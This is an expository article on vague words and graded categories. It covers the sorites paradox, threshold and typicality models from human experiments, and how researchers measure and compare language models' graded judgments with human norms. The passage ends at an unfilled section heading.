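# Vague words and graded categories in language models

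## Vague words and graded categories in human judgment

A vague predicate is a word or phrase that has borderline cases and no agreed cut-off. A borderline case is one to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Tall" is the standard example. Few people would dispute that a man of 200 cm is tall or that a man of 160 cm is not, but a man of 180 cm is a borderline case, and measuring him again will not settle whether he is tall. Much everyday vocabulary is vague. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists adjectives ("old", "beautiful"), verbs ("love", "hate") and nouns ("heap", "game", "justice"). It contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings", which counting settles, with "Mary has many siblings", which can remain doubtful even after everyone has counted.

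Philosophers came to vague words and graded categories through a paradox, linguists through the meaning of adjectives and quantifiers, and psychologists through the way people sort things into categories such as "bird" and "furniture". More recently, the subject has extended to language models, computer systems that learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text. These systems learned "tall" and "bird" from human writing, so human usage is the obvious standard for judging theirs. But people's answers vary, and it takes some care to work out what that variation consists of.

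Some cases are doubtful only because we lack information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whom people cannot classify as obese or not obese by looking at him. His mother can calculate his body mass index, which may settle the question, so he is a borderline case only relative to one way of finding out. An absolute borderline case is one that no possible inquiry could settle, and such cases are what make a word vague. The range of borderline cases also has no clear boundary. Twilight is the borderline between day and night, but nobody can name the minute it begins. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Because of it, adding a "borderline" option to a questionnaire creates two unclear boundaries in place of one.

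### Vagueness and ambiguity

An ambiguous word has several meanings, while a vague word may have only one, with an unclear boundary. Most words are both, so the two are easy to confuse. "Child" is ambiguous because it can mean someone's offspring of any age or a young person. It is also vague, because even in the sense of "young person" it is unclear whether a sixteen-year-old counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two by whether a speaker can resolve the uncertainty by saying which sense she meant. That resolves the ambiguity but not the vagueness, since "person under eighteen" is not an ordinary sense of "child". If she sets the limit at eighteen, she is making a rule for a special purpose, and her listeners will understand it that way.

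Researchers use "vagueness" and "ambiguity" in different ways. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity because a vague word has many possible precise readings. On this account, the readings of a vague word like "tall" lie close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, use "ambiguity" for disagreement about criteria. For example, one person thinks hiking is a better example of a sport than darts because hiking is strenuous, while another prefers darts because it has rules. They use "vagueness" for disagreement about the cut-off on a single criterion, such as how strenuous a sport has to be. Much of this is a dispute about labels, but the difference between criteria and cut-offs is real and also appears in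 the experimental data, because "sport" and "furniture" are not based on a single scale like height.

### The sorites argument

Philosophers were drawn to vague words by the sorites paradox, which requires only two premises. Its name comes from the Greek *soros*, meaning "heap", and it is traditionally credited to Eubulides of Miletus, who lived around 400 BCE.

1. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap.
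2. If a collection of *n* grains makes a heap, then so does a collection of *n* − 1 grains.

If 10,000 grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then 9,999 grains make a heap, and so do 9,998. After 9,999 such steps, the argument concludes that one grain makes a heap, which is plainly false. Yet the starting point seems beyond question, the one-grain premise seems true because no one could point to the grain that matters, and each step uses only the most elementary rule of inference. The argument also runs upwards, from the premise that one grain is not a heap to the conclusion that no amount of sand is. It works for any other vague predicate whose cases can form a sorites series, which runs from a clear case to a clear non-case in small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to "child", one day at a time, and reaches the conclusion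 that someone 36,500 days old is a child.

Most people's first reaction is to reject the one-grain premise. In classical logic, rejecting it implies that there is some number *n* such that *n* grains make a heap and *n* − 1 grains do not. Vague words seem to lack such sharp boundaries, and the main theories of vagueness differ in how they respond to this problem.

Epistemicists accept that vague words have sharp boundaries. In the version that the philosopher Timothy Williamson defended in 1994, "heap" has an exact cut-off, which depends unpredictably on how a great many speakers use the word. Nobody can know where the cut-off is, because even a correct belief about a case so close to it would be correct only by luck. This view leaves logic unchanged and treats vagueness as a kind of ignorance. Critics find it hard to believe that such loose usage could fix a cut-off precise to a single grain.

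Supervaluationists consider every acceptable way of making a vague word precise. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise has no truth value. Every precise version of "heap" has a smallest heap, so the one-grain premise is false on all of them, though they do not all set the smallest heap at the same number of grains. This approach keeps the theorems of classical logic, but it also commits supervaluationists to saying that there is a cut-off even though it is not true of any number that it is the cut-off.

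Degree theorists treat truth as a matter of degree, from 0 to 1. "This is a heap" becomes slightly less true with every grain removed. Each step of the argument is almost completely true, but the small shortfalls add up over thousands of steps to a false conclusion. In fuzzy logic, the best-known degree theory, two statements joined by "and" take the lower of their two values. So if "Donald is bald" is true to degree 0.5, "Donald is bald and Donald is not bald" is also true to degree 0.5, and many philosophers consider this a reason to reject the theory.

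### The threshold model

Experimenters can do much of their work with a simpler model that does not commit them to any of these theories. It assumes that a speaker calls a man tall whenever his height exceeds some threshold, and that the threshold varies. The French mathematician Émile Borel had roughly this idea in 1907. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes him as saying that questions about whether "heap" applies are "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". He proposed a bell-shaped distribution in place of a fixed threshold.

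Let the thresholds for "tall", as applied to adult men, follow a normal distribution with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. The word applies at height *h* with a probability equal to the share of thresholds that lie below *h*:

P("tall" at *h*) = Φ((*h* − 180) / 5)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the proportion of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a given point. A few values show the shape.

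| Height | Standard deviations from the mean | Probability that "tall" applies |
|---|---|---|
| 170 cm | −2 | 0.02 |
| 175 cm | −1 | 0.16 |
| 180 cm | 0 | 0.50 |
| 185 cm | +1 | 0.84 |
| 190 cm | +2 | 0.98 |

A plot of these probabilities against height is an applicability curve. It is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat at the top. If the standard deviation shrank to zero, the curve would turn into a step at 180 cm, and "tall" would be as precise as "taller than 180 cm".

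The curve also helps explain why the sorites argument is persuasive. At its steepest, around 180 cm, the curve rises by about 0.08 per centimetre, or 0.008 per millimetre. The claim that any given millimetre makes no difference to whether someone is tall therefore has more than a 99% chance of being right. The mistake is to treat the small chance of error at each millimetre as zero, because these chances add up to 0.997 between 165 cm and 195 cm.

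A word with no fixed cut-off can still carry information, and the model can be used to calculate how much. Suppose a listener thinks a man is equally likely to be 175, 180 or 185 cm tall, and then hears that he is "tall". Multiplying the probability of each height by its value on the curve, then rescaling so that the results sum to 1, gives probabilities of 0.11, 0.33 and 0.56. The word shifts probability toward the taller heights without ruling any out, whereas "taller than 178 cm" would have ruled out 175 cm.

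The formula does not specify what the 0.16 at 175 cm is a fraction of. It could be a fraction of people, if every speaker has a fixed threshold and 16% of speakers have one below 175 cm. It could be a fraction of occasions, if one speaker's threshold drifts and she would call the same man tall 16% of the times she was asked. Or it could be a degree of truth, in which case everyone might agree that "he is tall" is 0.16 true and give the same rating every time. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) illustrates the problem with the question of whether chess is a sport. If 60% of a sample say yes, each person may be unsure and say yes with probability 0.6, or 60% may firmly believe that it is a sport and 40% firmly believe that it is not. Hampton thinks a mixture is most likely. One round of yes/no questions cannot distinguish between these readings, whether the answers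 come from people or from a language model. To separate them, an experimenter has to ask the same person twice or ask for a rating instead of a yes or no.

### Typicality and membership

Psychologists began studying graded categories in earnest in the 1970s, starting with ratings. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Rosch (1975) argued against the old view that a category is a list of necessary and sufficient features and that everything with those features belongs equally. She chose ten categories of common, picturable things: fruit, bird, vehicle, vegetable, sport, tool, toy, furniture, weapon and clothing. She listed 50 to 60 items for each, and 209 students, all native English speakers, rated every item on a 7-point scale for how well it fitted their idea or image of the category, with 1 meaning a very good example. The instructions explained that a retriever is a very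 "doggy" dog and a Pekinese is less so, regardless of which one a person would rather own.

The students had no trouble with this, and their average ratings were stable. When Rosch split the sample at random into halves, the mean ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category. Ratings from students on the west and east coasts of the United States correlated at 0.92 or higher. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave the top-ranked item a score of 1.

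Ratings of this kind measure typicality, or how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. Researchers have used them ever since as human norms, the published group ratings against which they compare other judgments. Two features of the design limit what the ratings can show. First, the correlations compare averages over roughly a hundred people each, which hides a good deal of individual disagreement. They show that the group has a stable ranking, but its members' own rankings may still be rather different. Second, a 7, the bottom of Rosch's scale, could mean either that an item was a very poor example of the category or that it did not belong to the category at all.

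The second limitation matters because a poor example of a category can still be a clear member of it. A penguin is an atypical bird because it does not fly or sing, and few people think of it first when they hear the word "bird", but nobody who understands the word doubts that a penguin is one. On a scale of graded membership from 0 (clearly outside the category) to 1 (clearly inside), robins and penguins both score 1, although robins score higher on typicality. Penguins are therefore not a borderline case of "bird", and a low typicality rating is not by itself evidence of vagueness.

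Some theorists, including the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith, concluded that typicality and membership must come from separate mental processes. Hampton argues that this does not follow, because both could depend, in different ways, on how similar the item is to a prototype (a summary representation of the category). Typicality keeps rising with similarity, while membership stays at 0 at first, climbs through a middle region and then levels off at 1, like the curve for "tall". He compares this to a piano, where two notes near the top of the keyboard can both be indisputably high even though one is higher. Similarly, the robin and the penguin are both past the threshold for "bird", but the robin is further past it.

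### Disagreement and changed answers

To test whether category membership itself has blurred edges, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 Princeton students 540 pairs such as "apple – fruit" and asked whether each item belonged to the category. The same students judged the pairs again about a month later. A separate group of 24 students rated the pairs for typicality, so that the experimenters could see at which levels of typicality students disagreed with each other or changed their answers.

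Students who were asked twice whether items belonged to a category agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They split over bookends, and many changed their answers. *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports that, overall, 17% of answers went against the majority and 12% changed between sessions. It gives figures of 19% and 10% for a later replication. These averages include many easy items, so they understate how unstable the answers were for borderline ones. *8.1 The Elements of Cognition*, a textbook chapter from Thompson Rivers University, reports that people changed their minds about borderline items, such as whether an olive is a fruit, up to 22% of the time.

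A retest provides some evidence about the three readings of the curve. Suppose answers varied only because people waver, and everyone had the same 0.6 probability of calling chess a sport each time they were asked. Then 40% of the answers would be minority answers, and 48% of people would change their answer on retest (0.6 × 0.4 for a yes followed by a no, and the same again for a no followed by a yes). Whatever the probability, pure wavering makes changes at least as common as minority answers. If answers varied only because people held different firm beliefs, nobody would change their answer. The observed rates, 12% changes and 17% minority answers, fit neither extreme. Hampton concludes from the gap between the two rates that people differ from one another in a partly consistent way and that each of them also wavers.

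In the same data, membership closely follows typicality. *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories* (Hampton, 1998) reanalysed 482 of the items, in 17 categories, and found a correlation of 0.89 between an item's mean typicality and the share of students who accepted it as a member. Some of that correlation comes from easy cases, since any sensible measure will separate a car from the animals. But when Hampton looked only at the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of the students had accepted, and adjusted for differences between the lists, predictions from typicality still correlated with the actual shares at 0.85.

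In 36 cases, the share of students who accepted an item as a member of a category differed substantially from what its typicality rating predicted. Aquatic mammals were rated as fairly typical fish, presumably because of their looks, but fewer students accepted them as fish than the ratings predicted. More students accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit than their modest typicality predicted. Orange juice appears to owe its typicality as a fruit merely to its association with fruit. People gave unfamiliar creatures such as the lamprey low typicality ratings but were still willing to accept them as category members. Typicality is therefore a good proxy for membership except when appearance and technical knowledge conflict.

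Most researchers had assumed that when a person changes her mind about whether something belongs to a category, her threshold has moved. For example, she might require a little more physical effort for something to count as a sport in May than she did in April. Verheyen and colleagues call this degree vagueness and distinguish it from criterial vagueness, where the criterion itself changes, for example from physical effort to competition. They asked 60 first-year psychology students in Leuven to classify 132 items twice, a month apart. Three of the categories were ordinary (fish, sports and tools), and three were made up for a purpose, such as things you rescue from a burning house. Most items were chosen to be borderline. The students changed 16% of their answers for the ordinary categories and 19% for the made-up ones. Only eight items drew the same answer from every student both times,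 and all eight were clear members, such as goldfish, tennis and hammer.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model that sorts people into two groups per category according to which items they favour. If a student's two sets of answers fell into different groups, the researchers inferred that her criteria had changed. This happened for at least one category in 73% of the students. That figure is probably too high, because the model assigns each set of answers to the more likely group even when the margin is narrow. Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that each speaker applies a word like "sport" using one fixed scale and a cut-off that varies. The simple threshold model works best for words such as "tall", where everybody agrees on what to measure.

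### Twelve adjectives on a slider

Cremers and Kalvelyte (2024) studied adjectives on measurable scales in *An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences*. They recruited 295 people online and excluded 13 for careless answers. Each participant saw one of twelve adjectives and eight items with their measurements (eight students and their heights, for example), and set a slider for each item to show how far the adjective applied. Only about two dozen people judged each adjective, but each gave graded answers across a whole scale.

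Six of the adjectives ("tall", "powerful", "young", "hot", "expensive" and "large") were relative, meaning that their standard depends on context. None of them had a point on the scale from which all participants agreed that the word applied. The ratings rose gradually, and people differed. The other six were absolute adjectives, such as "full", "late" and "profitable", which have a natural boundary. A flight, for example, is full when it has no empty seats. The ratings did not show a clean step at that boundary either, though one would expect it. Linguists still disagree about whether this is real vagueness or only loose talk, as when people call a flight full with two seats left.

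The ratings for one adjective, "complete", were misleading. The items were investigations, each with a percentage of completion, and many participants simply copied the percentage onto the slider. Their answers form a smoothly graded curve that has little to do with the meaning of "complete", so a smooth set of ratings can come from the response scale as well as from the word.

After setting the sliders, the participants judged sentences such as "All of the students who drink coffee are tall", and Cremers and Kalvelyte tried to predict those judgments from each person's own slider settings. Suppose someone rates student A as tall to degree 0.8 and student B to degree 0.6. Gödel logic, one version of fuzzy logic, takes the lower value and predicts 0.6 for "Students A and B are tall". Product logic multiplies the values and predicts 0.48. Łukasiewicz logic adds them, subtracts 1 and predicts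 0.4. On the borderline cases, Gödel logic came closest to people's judgments, and for some types of sentence the other two did worse than a constant guess of 0.5.

This result fits degrees of truth, but Cremers and Kalvelyte prove that it fits epistemicism equally well. Epistemicists hold that "tall" has a single sharp threshold and that people are merely uncertain where it lies. If the shorter student exceeds the threshold, so does the taller one, so the probability that both exceed it is the probability that the shorter one does, which is again 0.6. Words with unrelated thresholds would distinguish the two accounts. If Ann is borderline tall and borderline rich, at 0.5 each, the degree theory gives 0.5 for "Ann is tall and rich", while uncertainty about two independent thresholds gives 0.25. Cremers and Kalvelyte leave that experiment to future research. The existing evidence they review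 is mixed. People partly accept "Mary is tall and not tall" when Mary is borderline, which fits degrees of truth, but they treat vague words much as they treat plain ignorance, which fits epistemicism.

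## How a graded judgment is measured in a language model

Like the people in these experiments, a language model can answer yes or no, answer the same question many times, or give a rating. Researchers can also read the probability of each answer before the model gives one, and the numbers the model uses to represent a word, neither of which they can read in a person. These different measures of how far a model applies a word such as "tall" can give different results for the same model.

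### The probability of "yes"

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and the software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. To measure a judgment, an experimenter writes a question such as "A man's height is 186 cm. Is he tall? Answer yes or no", and reads the scores for "yes" and "no" at the point where the answer would begin. If these are the only two options, the probability of "yes" is

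p(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no) / T))

Here z_yes and z_no are the two scores, exp is the exponential function and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Only the gap between the scores matters, and a gap of zero gives 0.5. Lowering the temperature magnifies the gap, so the more likely answer comes up more often, while raising it brings the two answers closer to an even split.

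Suppose the gap is 2 for the man of 186 cm and shrinks by a third of a point for each centimetre below that, reaching zero at 180 cm. The table shows how the probability at 186 cm and the borderline region change. The borderline region here is the range of heights over which the probability rises from 0.16 to 0.84.

| Temperature | Probability of "yes" at 186 cm | Width of the borderline region |
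|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 5 cm |
| 1 | 0.88 | 10 cm |
| 2 | 0.73 | 20 cm |

At a temperature of 1, this is nearly the same curve as the earlier illustration for "tall". As the temperature approaches zero, the curve becomes a step, although the model hasn't changed. The midpoint stays at 180 cm at every temperature. Because the slope depends partly on the sampling setting, a claim that a model uses "tall" more sharply than people do means little unless it includes the temperature.

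The formula also ignores every answer other than "yes" and "no". *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) uses the term "unexpressed mass" for the probability of answers the experimenter hasn't listed. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, "no" 0.2 and everything else 0.5, the formula returns 0.6, just as it would for a model that gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4. With a vague word, the ignored half may consist of replies such as "it depends", which a researcher would want to know about.

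The first token also does not always match the answer that follows. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in six chat models. On survey questions about public issues, they differed in 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13% for the largest. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, since the smallest model declined to answer about half the questions. These models are old, but the problem can still arise with a question such as "Is this harmful?", which a model is likely to refuse to answer. Experimenters can reduce the mismatch by starting the model's reply with "My answer is", or they can use the written answer instead. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that written answers were more robust than first-token probabilities when researchers altered the questions.

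### The share of "yes" in repeated answers

Many companies do not let outsiders see the scores. An experimenter can instead ask the same question repeatedly, each time in a new conversation, and count the answers. At a temperature of 1, the share of "yes" answers estimates the probability of "yes". If the true probability is 0.6, the standard error is 0.11 with 20 answers and 0.05 with 100, so an estimate from 20 answers could easily fall anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

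Repeated sampling is the counterpart of McCloskey and Glucksberg's retest, except that the model's earlier answers are not in its input. One advantage is that it counts whatever the model writes, including refusals. It also suits models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because it averages over many lines of reasoning, whereas the probability of the final "yes" depends on the single line of reasoning before it.

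Temperature affects the count just as it affects the formula, but users cannot always control it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature in a request without returning an error, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. OpenRouter reports the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. An experimenter who tries to compare two temperatures on either model may therefore not realize that both runs used the same setting.

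### A requested number

A third method is to ask the model, "From 0 to 100, how far does 'tall' apply to a man of 186 cm?" This corresponds to the slider in Cremers and Kalvelyte's study. As with people, it can also distinguish the degree to which "tall" applies from how often the model would call the man tall, because the model might write 60 every time.

The choice of scale affects how closely a model's ratings agree with people's, and temperature matters less. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items, including toxic statements and moral choices, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only when two sets of ratings match in value as well as order. The correlation between the average human rating and the average model rating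 was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Varying the temperature between 0.1 and 1.0 changed the 0–5 result by less than 0.04 in both of the models they tested this on.

Differences of this size on 150 items are a weak reason to prefer 0–5. Comparing each model's own ratings across scales is more informative. If a model stretched one internal score to fit whatever scale it was given, its ratings would agree almost perfectly after conversion to a common range. Average agreement was 0.96 for moral choices and 0.95 for toxicity, but only 0.74 for the quality of open-ended answers.

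A badly chosen scale can distort a model's toxicity ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences that 15 people had each rated from 1 to 7. With all ratings converted to that range, changing only the scale moved a model's average rating by 0.19 points on average and by as much as 0.93. Most of this came from a scale from −3 to 3, on which the models rated sentences as too toxic. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that the models treated 0 as "neutral", although a harmless sentence should get −3 on that scale and a 0 converts to 4 out of 7. Without this scale, the average shift was only 0.07. More detailed instructions also reduced the problem.

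### The similarity of embeddings

The fourth method compares embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words or texts internally, so the researcher doesn't need to ask the model a question. The researcher treats the lists for "robin" and "bird" as arrows and computes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This avoids having to set a temperature or deal with refusals, but it doesn't produce a verdict on whether a robin is a bird. A cosine of 0.6 does not mean that something is 60% a bird, and the researcher has to get a cut-off for membership from another source. Embeddings also reflect association of any kind, so "orange juice" may be close to "fruit" for the same reason that people rated it a fairly typical fruit. Embeddings are therefore better suited to predicting typicality than to deciding membership.

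Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, tried all four kinds of measurement on one set of questions about irony, humour, metaphor and similar uses of language. The results depended on the method, and the best method differed between models. Embeddings and ratings generally did worse than the other methods, and the researchers advised against ratings. Newer models' ratings match people's closely, so that advice is outdated, but the dependence on method is still a problem for anyone who reports only one.

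### What a probability of 0.6 stands for

If a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a particular politician is tall, it may have no reliable information about his height. Stating in the question that he is 181 cm tall removes that uncertainty, but two other explanations remain. The probability can reflect uncertainty about whether the word "tall" applies at that height. It can also reflect the mix of usage in the training text, if 60% of writers called such men tall and 40% did not, all with complete confidence. The same two explanations remained when 60% of a sample called chess a sport.

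Some of the 0.6 may come from the words "yes" and "no" rather than from tallness. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models texts that fixed the odds, such as the toss of a fair coin. They found that the probabilities still depended on which words named the outcomes, the order of those words and how common they were. In the example above, a constant bonus of 1 point for "yes" would move the boundary from 180 cm to 177 cm.

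Wagner and Abend (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Express Your Doubts*. If answers split 60/40, a system meant to imitate text should reproduce that split, but one meant to give the best answer should choose the majority answer every time, just as someone betting on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time should always bet on heads. So a model that had learned human usage of "tall" perfectly could still say "yes" with near certainty at 181 cm and "no" at 179 cm. A steep yes/no curve therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a graded concept. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model for an explicit number instead, though they accept that these numbers are often inaccurate.

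They also warn against treating the spread of opinion as the truth, since a model should not assign a 10% probability to the Earth being flat just because 10% of people believe it is. This warning applies less to vague words. Unless the epistemicists are right, the 40% who would not call the man tall are not making a mistake, so the spread of human usage is a reasonable target.

### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

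An experimenter can also compare the probabilities of two ordinary sentences, such as "At 186 cm, he is tall" and "At 186 cm, he is short", without asking the model a question. Most research on whether this gives the same result as asking concerns grammar. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" with their probabilities after a question about which word was most likely to come next. Across six models and four tasks, reading the probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as asking. The two methods' results differed more as the question became less like plain next-word prediction. Wagner and Abend reply that the probabilities should differ, because the probability of "are" after the phrase alone should match how often writers use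 it, whereas the best answer to the question is always "are".

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*) tested 21 models on grammar and found that asking a model and reading its probabilities were both accurate. Asking worked better in models with at least 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than in smaller ones. But the two methods agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. A model's answer about a word is therefore poor evidence of how it would use that word in a sentence.

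Results also depend on the form of the question. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models on pairs of sentences that differed only in which word carried the emphasis. When asked to choose between the two sentences, the best model was right 95% of the time. Models generally did worse on yes/no questions about one sentence at a time, and they stayed close to chance on these questions when random symbols replaced ordinary marks of emphasis such as capitals. This is a problem for the study of vague words, because asking which of two men is better described as tall can put cases in order, but only a judgment about one man at a time can show where "tall" stops applying.

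Token probabilities can track degrees of human acceptance. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reanalysed 80 sentences that an earlier team had given to both people and models. The more probable a sentence was relative to a near-identical counterpart, the larger the share of people who tended to accept it, with correlations of about 0.7 in the two models they examined. The earlier team had also reported that models were biased towards "yes", but in three of the four models retested, this bias disappeared when the models received the same instructions as the people.

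### Training after pretraining

After pretraining, which teaches a model to predict text, developers train it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers. This stage, called post-training, can considerably widen the gaps between scores. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five models before and after post-training on about 22,000 factual questions. Before it, each model gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with a probability of at least 0.95. Afterwards the range was 560 to 2,061, a 10- to 35-fold increase. The chat format explains part of the increase, but without it one post-trained model still made 864 such errors, compared with 63 before post-training. Repeated sampling would not have revealed most of these errors, because 68% of them recurred as the same wrong answer when the researchers drew ten new answers at a temperature of 0.7.

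Researchers disagree about which part of post-training harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributes the harm to training on example answers and finds that training on human feedback adds little. Huang and colleagues conclude that both contribute.

These figures do not apply directly to "tall", because borderline cases, unlike factual questions, have no right answers. The arithmetic still applies, so doubling every gap has exactly the same effect as halving the temperature, and would shrink the borderline region in the example from 10 cm to 5 cm. An experimenter with access only to the finished chat model cannot tell from the curve whether the model learned a sharp boundary or post-training sharpened a gradual one.

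Some of the certainty may be only about the form of the reply. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the post-trained version of Google's Gemma 4 31B gave its preferred first token a probability of 0.995 when solving maths problems. Its solutions were correct about as often when the researchers forced it to start with less likely tokens, so the 0.995 reflected a habit of opening replies in a particular way.

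### Five tests of a boundary

A single score for resemblance to people would mix up properties that can come apart, so it is better to test them separately.

The boundary is the point where the probability of "yes" passes 0.5, or where a rating passes the middle of its scale. Temperature cannot move the 0.5 point, but a bias towards "yes" can, so experimenters should also ask the question in a form where "no" means the word applies.

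The width of the borderline region is much harder to compare with human data because it depends on temperature and post-training, so a match at one temperature may be a coincidence. Ratings avoid most of this problem if the model doesn't just copy a number from the question, as many people did when they rated how "complete" an investigation was.

Correct ordering means that the model ranks cases as people do and never counts a man of 185 cm as less tall than one of 183 cm. The usual measure is the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Temperature does not affect the order of the probabilities. Easy cases inflate the correlation, so it helps to recalculate it for the doubtful cases alone, as Hampton did.

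People also change where they draw the boundary of a vague word depending on context. For example, a height that is tall for a jockey is short for a basketball player. A model that uses "tall" as people do should move its boundary in the same direction and by a similar amount.

The last test is stability under rewording. A boundary is brittle if it moves when the question is reworded but the case and the standard stay the same, as when "Is he tall?" becomes "Would you describe him as tall?" Researchers often measure this by the flip rate, the share of cases in which a verdict reverses after a specified change to the input. The flip rate must be compared with a baseline, because sampled answers to an identical question can also differ, just as people changed some of their category judgments on a retest. Which cases flip also matters. A small shift in the boundary will reverse the verdict on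 a man of 180 cm, but a rewording that reverses the verdict on a man of 200 cm points to a more serious fault.

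## Typicality and category membership compared with human norms

Most research on graded categories in language models has tested whether a model ranks members of a category by typicality as people do, for example by placing robins above penguins as examples of "bird". Some of the human norms, like Rosch's, are ratings. Others record how many people name an item when asked to list birds or fruits, on the assumption that typical members come to mind first. The results depend heavily on how researchers measure the model's judgment. Embeddings and word probabilities agree with the norms weakly or moderately, while the ratings that a chat model gives on request agree with them about as well as one person's ratings do.

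### Embeddings and word probabilities up to 2024

In 2019, Tom Heyman and Geert Heyman tested word2vec, a program that gives each word a single embedding based on the words found near it in text. They used the cosine between "robin" and "bird" to predict how typical a bird the robin is. The average correlation with human ratings across 16 categories was only 0.29, according to Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*

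Word probabilities did slightly better. In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) measured the probability of the category word after each of Rosch's 565 items, such as "bird" after "A robin is a" or "A penguin is a". They used the category word as the target because a rare word like "ostrich" has a low probability however typical the bird is. The correlations with Rosch's ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41 in models such as BERT and GPT-2, and larger models generally did better. A simpler program that only counted sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia had the lowest correlation, but it came close to several of the smaller models, so some of the agreement may come from stock phrases.

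Misra and colleagues also tested whether typicality affects inference. People who learn that robins have some unfamiliar property are more willing to conclude that all birds have it than people who learn the same about penguins. The researchers invented properties, such as being able to "dax", and measured the probability that models assigned to "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax". After the researchers adjusted for models' tendency to repeat phrases they have just read, the correlations with typicality were between 0.27 and 0.45. These correlations are modest, but they come from a test of how a model uses a category, which ratings do not directly measure.

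Each of these results came from a single copy of each model, which is a little like testing one person. In *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 50 copies of each model, each with a random tenth of its units switched off. Typicality still predicted the probabilities in nearly every category, but the overall correlation was lower than in the intact model. The researchers also found no correlation between an item's typicality and its frequency in BERT's training text, so a preference for common words doesn't explain the effect, at least in BERT.

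Roberts and colleagues point out a problem with using sentences like these. "A sparrow is a bird" is so obvious that people rarely write it. They suggest this is one reason the altered copies of GPT-2 disagreed more about typical items than about atypical ones. If they are right, a plainly true sentence can be improbable, which makes its probability a poor guide to typicality.

Words with several meanings cause another problem. "Orange" can be a fruit, a colour or a company, and word2vec combines these meanings in one embedding, while people who rate oranges as fruit ignore the other meanings. Renner, Denis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks*, grouped BERT's embeddings of each word from many sentences, so that different meanings could have different embeddings. This predicted typicality substantially better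 than earlier methods. Combining BERT with WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, raised the correlation with human ratings above 0.5. BERT was among the models Misra and colleagues tested, so their low figures were partly a result of how they measured typicality.

Vemuri and colleagues used newer norms, for which about 250 Americans had listed as many members of each category as they could in 30 seconds. They compared each item's embedding with the average embedding of its category. MiniLM, the best of their text models, had an average correlation of 0.43 with the norms across 27 categories. GloVe, a word-embedding program almost as old as word2vec, reached 0.42, and an embedding model sold by OpenAI reached 0.30. The best model that processed photographs of the items reached only 0.15. The best pairing of a text model with an image model reached 0.50,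 but adding a second predictor always improves the fit somewhat.

### Two studies from 2025

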